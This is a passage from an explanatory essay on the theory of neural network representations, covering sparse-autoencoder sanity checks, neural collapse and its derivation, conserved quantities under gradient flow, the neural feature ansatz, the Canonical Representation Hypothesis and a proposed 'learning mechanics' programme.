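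However, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that similar scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing transformer than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare or match a single input symbol. If so, random networks look interpretable mostly when the input is already divided into meaningful units.

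These results suggest that the power law in feature frequencies could come from the data. If most latents of a random network stand for single words, their frequencies should roughly follow a power law, because word frequencies do (Zipf's law). The law is evidence about training only if a copy of the model with random weights gives a different curve.

The SAE is a third possible source of regularities, besides the data and the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a trained language model but restricted the SAE, fixing parts of it at random values or keeping them close to those values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a few latents. But under the mildest restriction the SAE could still learn a good deal, because a direction could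 turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a feature could reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss. The data had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with widely varying frequencies. Three of the four SAE designs reproduced 71 per cent of the variance but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them among the most common. A frequency curve drawn from such an SAE would describe the common features and miss nearly all the rare ones.

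### What each side can claim

The experiments support different answers for different patterns:

| Pattern | What the data determine | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of months | The order and the relative sizes of the waves | A narrow layer, or weight decay |
| Circle that survives deletion | The season of many other words | Far fewer dimensions than words |
| Circle in modular addition | The correct answers, not the inputs | A task that requires the calculation |
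| Linear maps for facts | How often the pair occurs (a correlation) | Possibly a large enough model |
| Broad categories before fine ones | The strength of each pattern | A hidden layer and small starting weights |
| Opposite pairs | Features that are rarely active together | A ReLU and too few dimensions |
| Latents for single words | The vocabulary | Nothing learned by the language model |

Data statistics predict the shape of a representation better than they predict whether a given layer will show that shape. With the counts and one fitted constant, the symmetry theory predicts the geometry of the months without examining a network. But when Prieto and colleagues widened a network, the same counts produced a circle, opposite pairs or perpendicular directions, depending on its width.

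Some patterns depend little on similarity in the data. In neural collapse, for example, the loss and the penalty on the weights determine the geometry, so the network's representations of cats end up as far from those of dogs as from those of trucks.

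## What does a first-principles theory provide that an empirical fit does not?

Neural collapse was derived mathematically less than a year after it was observed. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three network designs and seven datasets with equally many images per class. They kept training after the networks made almost no errors on the training images, while the loss was still falling. The last hidden layer's activations for each image converged to the average for its class. These class averages became equally distant from the overall average and from each other, so that cats were as far from dogs as from trucks. Each class's weight vector in the output layer aligned with that class's average, and the network came to pick the class with the nearest average.

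With C classes, the cosine between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.11 for ten classes. Equally spaced directions can't be further apart than this. If C vectors of length 1 all have cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(C − 1).

The formula has no adjustable constants, so it is a stronger claim than most power laws researchers have fitted to networks. But nobody could tell from the measurements alone when the pattern would fail.

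### Deriving the collapse

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, made the problem solvable by ignoring every layer below the last hidden one. They treat the activation h for each training image as a free variable that training can set to any value. With N images, the training objective becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{CE}(Wh_i+b,\ y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_i\lVert h_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

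where CE is the cross-entropy loss, yᵢ is the correct class and the other terms are weight decay.

Under this formula, images of the same class end up at the same point. Cross-entropy is a convex function of h, so replacing the activations of a class with their average never raises the total cross-entropy, and it lowers the penalty on length. Cross-entropy alone would push the classes apart without limit, but because length is penalized, the loss is lowest when equally common classes are spread evenly.

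Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimum has this geometry if the classes are equally large and the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. With more dimensions than classes, the loss decreases in some direction from every other point where the gradient is zero, so training shouldn't get stuck. This fits their experiments, in which three quite different optimisers all led to collapse.

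The conditions also show where the result doesn't apply. A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens, some far more common than others, and its activations usually have far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. C points need at least C − 1 dimensions to be equally far apart, so such a model can't space its tokens equally.

A derivation can also predict a failure that nobody has seen. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied a similar model with seven large classes and three small ones. As the ratio of large to small class size grows, the weight vectors for the small classes move closer together. Above a certain ratio they coincide, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart. Fang and colleagues then trained an image classifier with up to 5,000 images in each large class and fewer in each small one, and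 the small classes' weight vectors merged at almost exactly the predicted ratio. A formula fitted to Papyan and colleagues' balanced datasets would not have predicted this.

The derivation also has a practical use, because it gives the final geometry in advance. Zhu and colleagues fixed the output weights in that arrangement and reduced the layer's width to the number of classes. This cut one network's memory use by more than 20 per cent, with no loss of accuracy.

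Still, this derivation is from a model of a network, and it doesn't explain how the lower layers produce the activations. Fang and colleagues assume that those layers can produce any activations whose total squared length stays below a limit, and admit that this assumption isn't rigorous. If the limit applied to any power other than the square, their model wouldn't collapse.

Collapse also doesn't mean that a network has learned anything about the images, since Zhu and colleagues saw it in networks trained on random labels. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse doesn't carry over to test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse in training went with worse test performance, although Papyan and colleagues had linked collapse to better accuracy on new images. The theorem concerns only the training images,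 so it gives no reason to expect collapse on test images or better test performance.

### A quantity that training can't change

Some regularities follow from a symmetry of the network and don't require a simplified model of its layers. For example, the smallest two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by weights a and then b, so its output is abx. The loss depends only on the product ab, so doubling a and halving b doesn't change the loss.

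For a tiny change of this kind, the weights move in the direction (a, −b). The loss is flat in that direction, so the gradient has no component along it. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, this means

$$a\,\frac{da}{dt} - b\,\frac{db}{dt} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a^2-b^2 = \text{constant}$$

Suppose the loss is lowest when ab = 1.4. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.2, the constant a² − b² is 0.96, and the weights must end at a = 1.4 and b = 1. If it starts at a = 0.2 and b = 1, they end at a = 1 and b = 1.4. The two networks compute the same function, but the hidden activation ax is 1.4 times as large in the first. This difference comes entirely from the starting weights, not from the data.

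For weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the conserved quantity is

$$W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$$

Shi, Han and colleagues used the same quantity to explain why two linear autoencoders can learn different distances from the same data.

In real training a² − b² isn't quite constant, and we can calculate how it changes. With weight decay of strength λ, it shrinks as e^(−2λt), so with λ = 0.01 it falls to 14 per cent of its starting value by t = 100. With finite steps of size η and no weight decay, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the loss with respect to ab.

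Other symmetries give other quantities. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by it without changing the output. Simon and colleagues list similar symmetries in normalisation layers, in the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, and in attention. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) gives equations that describe exactly how 12,751 combinations of weights change as an image classifier trains, including the effects of weight decay, momentum, random batches and finite steps. The classifier has millions of weights, so the equations describe only a small part of what it learns.

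A symmetry of the loss also isn't always a symmetry of training, as *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) points out. If a layer normalises its activations, doubling its weights leaves the loss unchanged but halves the gradient, so training follows a different path.

### The neural feature ansatz

For other regularities, theorists have only part of a derivation. The neural feature ansatz, which *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) proposed, concerns a network's first layer. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ records which directions in the input that layer amplifies. A second matrix, the average gradient outer product, records which directions the output is most sensitive to. The ansatz is that after training

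$$W_1^\top W_1 \propto \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^\top\big]\Big)^{\alpha}$$

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as whether the person is smiling, the correlation between the two matrices was between 0.970 and 0.998.

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses ½ for the exponent α, a choice that follows earlier work. It notes that the match is usually high but imperfect, and that it depends on the starting weights, the design, the data and the training procedure.

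*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) derives the exponent α for linear networks. In a chain of L layers that each multiply by the same weight w, the gradient is w^L and its square is w^(2L). The square of the first weight, w², is the L-th root of w^(2L), so α is 1/L, and the value ½ is right only for two layers.

The proof requires neighbouring layers to be balanced, meaning that the conserved quantity is zero. Without balance, the ansatz can fail. If the two small networks above are combined into one network with two inputs and two outputs, the first-layer matrix has 1.96 and 1 on its diagonal, while both diagonal entries of the gradient matrix are 1.96, so no power of the gradient matrix is proportional to the first-layer matrix. Weight decay removes the imbalance, so the ansatz becomes accurate as training goes on. In a network with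 five linear layers, the cosine between the two sides of the ansatz rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after it.

Outside linear networks the ansatz can fail outright. Tansley and colleagues consider a network with two ReLU neurons that outputs ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which fits its target perfectly. If all combinations of signs are equally likely, the two matrices are

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top\big] = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

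and again no power makes them proportional. But with α = ½ their cosine is still 0.97. High scores are easier to reach with such small matrices, but the example shows that a high score can hide a real failure.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the ansatz with a relation derived from the conditions that hold at a minimum. Take a layer that turns h_a into h_b = Wh_a, and let g_a and g_b be minus the gradients of the loss with respect to the two. At a minimum, the pull of the data on the weights balances weight decay, so λW = E[g_b h_aᵀ]. Multiplying by Wᵀ and using g_a = Wᵀg_b gives

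$$\lambda\,W^\top W = \mathbb{E}\big[g_a h_a^\top\big]$$

The theorem proved by Boix-Adsera and colleagues has no exponent to choose, and we know it requires weight decay and a network that has finished training. They report that it matches trained networks more closely than the neural feature ansatz does and explains why the ansatz works in most settings.

### Six alignments and their exceptions

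Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a broader rule, the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. It concerns three matrices on each side of a layer:

| | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | H_a = E[h_a h_aᵀ] | H_b = E[h_b h_bᵀ] |
| Gradients | G_a = E[g_a g_aᵀ] | G_b = E[g_b g_bᵀ] |
| Weights | WᵀW | WWᵀ |

The hypothesis is that, after training, the three matrices in each column are proportional to one another, which gives six pairwise relations. If so, activations vary most in the directions that most affect the loss, and the weights amplify those directions.

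Ziyin and colleagues explain the six relations as a balance between noise from random batches, which spreads the activations out, and weight decay, which shrinks them. By the end of training, the two effects cancel. The proof assumes that activations and gradients have about the same length for every input, but it does not require a particular loss, architecture or activation function. For a classifier that fits its training data perfectly, the six relations are equivalent to neural collapse if the gradients meet one further condition.

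The proof also shows a flaw in the neural feature ansatz. Suppose we record one of a network's outputs in units that make it ten times larger, and change the loss to convert it back. Training is unaffected, but that output now counts 100 times as much in the gradient matrix, so the ansatz can't hold in both sets of units. The table instead uses gradients of the loss, which don't depend on the units.

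All six relations can hold exactly only if the weights stop moving, and noise from small batches keeps them moving. Ziyin and colleagues therefore expect exceptions, and they derive what these look like. Suppose only two relations hold, G_b ∝ WWᵀ on the output side and H_a ∝ G_a on the input side. Because G_a = WᵀG_bW and H_b = WH_aWᵀ,

$$H_a \propto G_a \propto (W^\top W)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad H_b \propto (WW^\top)^3 \propto G_b^3$$

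so the activations follow a power law in the gradients with an exponent of 3. Other pairs of relations give other exponents. In a transformer with six layers and about 100 million weights, the exponent was about 3 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 1 in the rest.

Few other theories of representations have predicted whole-number exponents that were later observed. But this one allows at least 22 combinations of relations, called phases, and can't yet predict which phase a given layer will be in, so a match is easier to find.

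The alignment score is also lenient. It is the correlation between the entries of two matrices, so it equals 1 whenever the matrices differ only by a constant factor and a constant added to every entry. The two matrices in the ReLU counterexample would score 1.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want one theory, which they call learning mechanics, to explain all these rules. They require it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By fundamental they mean that its assumptions must eventually follow from the basic description of training. The neural collapse proof doesn't yet meet this requirement, because its assumption of free activations hasn't been derived from that description. By humble they mean that the theory should include a statement of where it breaks down.

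They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is coming: solvable models such as linear networks, limits such as infinite width, empirical laws, training settings whose effects theorists can separate, and patterns that recur across networks. Several of them produced some of these results, so they are partly assessing their own work.

One empirical law concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the loss along some direction is ½sx², each gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηs, so once s exceeds 2/η, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last. When researchers train networks on the whole dataset at each step, sharpness rises to about 2/η (200 when η = 0.01) and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops there, but for realistic networks they can't yet explain why it rises in the first place.

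The clearest practical success of first-principles theory is a method for scaling a network's settings with its width so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one.

Simon and colleagues call predicting scaling-law exponents in advance a decisive test of the programme, but they concede that no theory yet predicts them reliably.

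Learning mechanics has been compared to physics, and interpretability to biology. A mathematical theory can't be used to determine what a feature means, and interpretability is still largely qualitative. Interpretability researchers assume that features are directions, that each mechanism sits in an identifiable part of the network, that few features are active at once, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. Learning mechanics could be used to work out when each assumption should hold. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find patterns for theorists to explain, such as the circle formed by representations of the months.

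### Reasons to doubt the programme

Some critics object that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the networks worth explaining are recent and that experiments on them are inexpensive to run. Others object that solvable models are far too simple to explain a language model. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of single parts are already useful, as with learning rates. Still others say the field needs a theory of data rather than of networks, but Simon and colleagues think it needs both. The circle of months supports their view, since it depends on both the word counts and the network's width.

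Other doubts are harder to answer. One is that what a network learns may depend too much on chance. In Chughtai and colleagues' small networks, the random seed determined which of the available features each network learned, so a theory of which features are available may not help someone studying one particular network.

Data may also be too irregular for a first-principles theory. The neural collapse theorem avoids this problem because it uses only the images' labels, not the images themselves. Most questions about language models depend on the data itself. Even the smooth curve that represents years has kinks at the two world wars.

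The useful regularities may also be local, as they seem to be in Ziyin and colleagues' transformer, where neighbouring layers follow different exponents. An engineer working on one layer may find a measurement of that layer more useful than a theory with 22 phases.

### Two philosophers on neural collapse

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright generalized this last doubt in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983). She argued that fundamental laws are true of the objects in our models, while formulas fitted to particular systems come closer to describing real things. For example, Newton's law of gravity gives the total force between two bodies only when no other force acts, so two electrically charged bodies don't obey it.

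Neural collapse fits her argument well. The theorem holds exactly for a classifier whose activations can take any value, and no such classifier exists. In a real network with ten classes, the cosines might range from −0.08 to −0.14, and a table of the measured values would describe that network better than the theoretical −0.11.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward judges a generalisation by whether it still holds when someone intervenes. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause one. On this view, a good explanation tells us what would happen if we changed something.

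The theory of neural collapse predicts what happens when training conditions change. Collapse still happened when researchers changed the optimiser, and when they made some classes much smaller, those classes merged where the theory predicted. The table of cosines describes one network accurately, but we can't use it to predict either result. Woodward's test also counts against the idea that collapse makes a network more accurate on new images, since in some settings a change that strengthened collapse came with lower accuracy.

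Even without a derivation, engineers can use fitted scaling laws to predict the loss of a larger model before they train it, and this works well within the range of sizes they have tested. But when Barkeshli and colleagues changed the training text, the exponent changed too. Without a theory of what the exponent depends on, researchers have to measure it again for each new kind of text.
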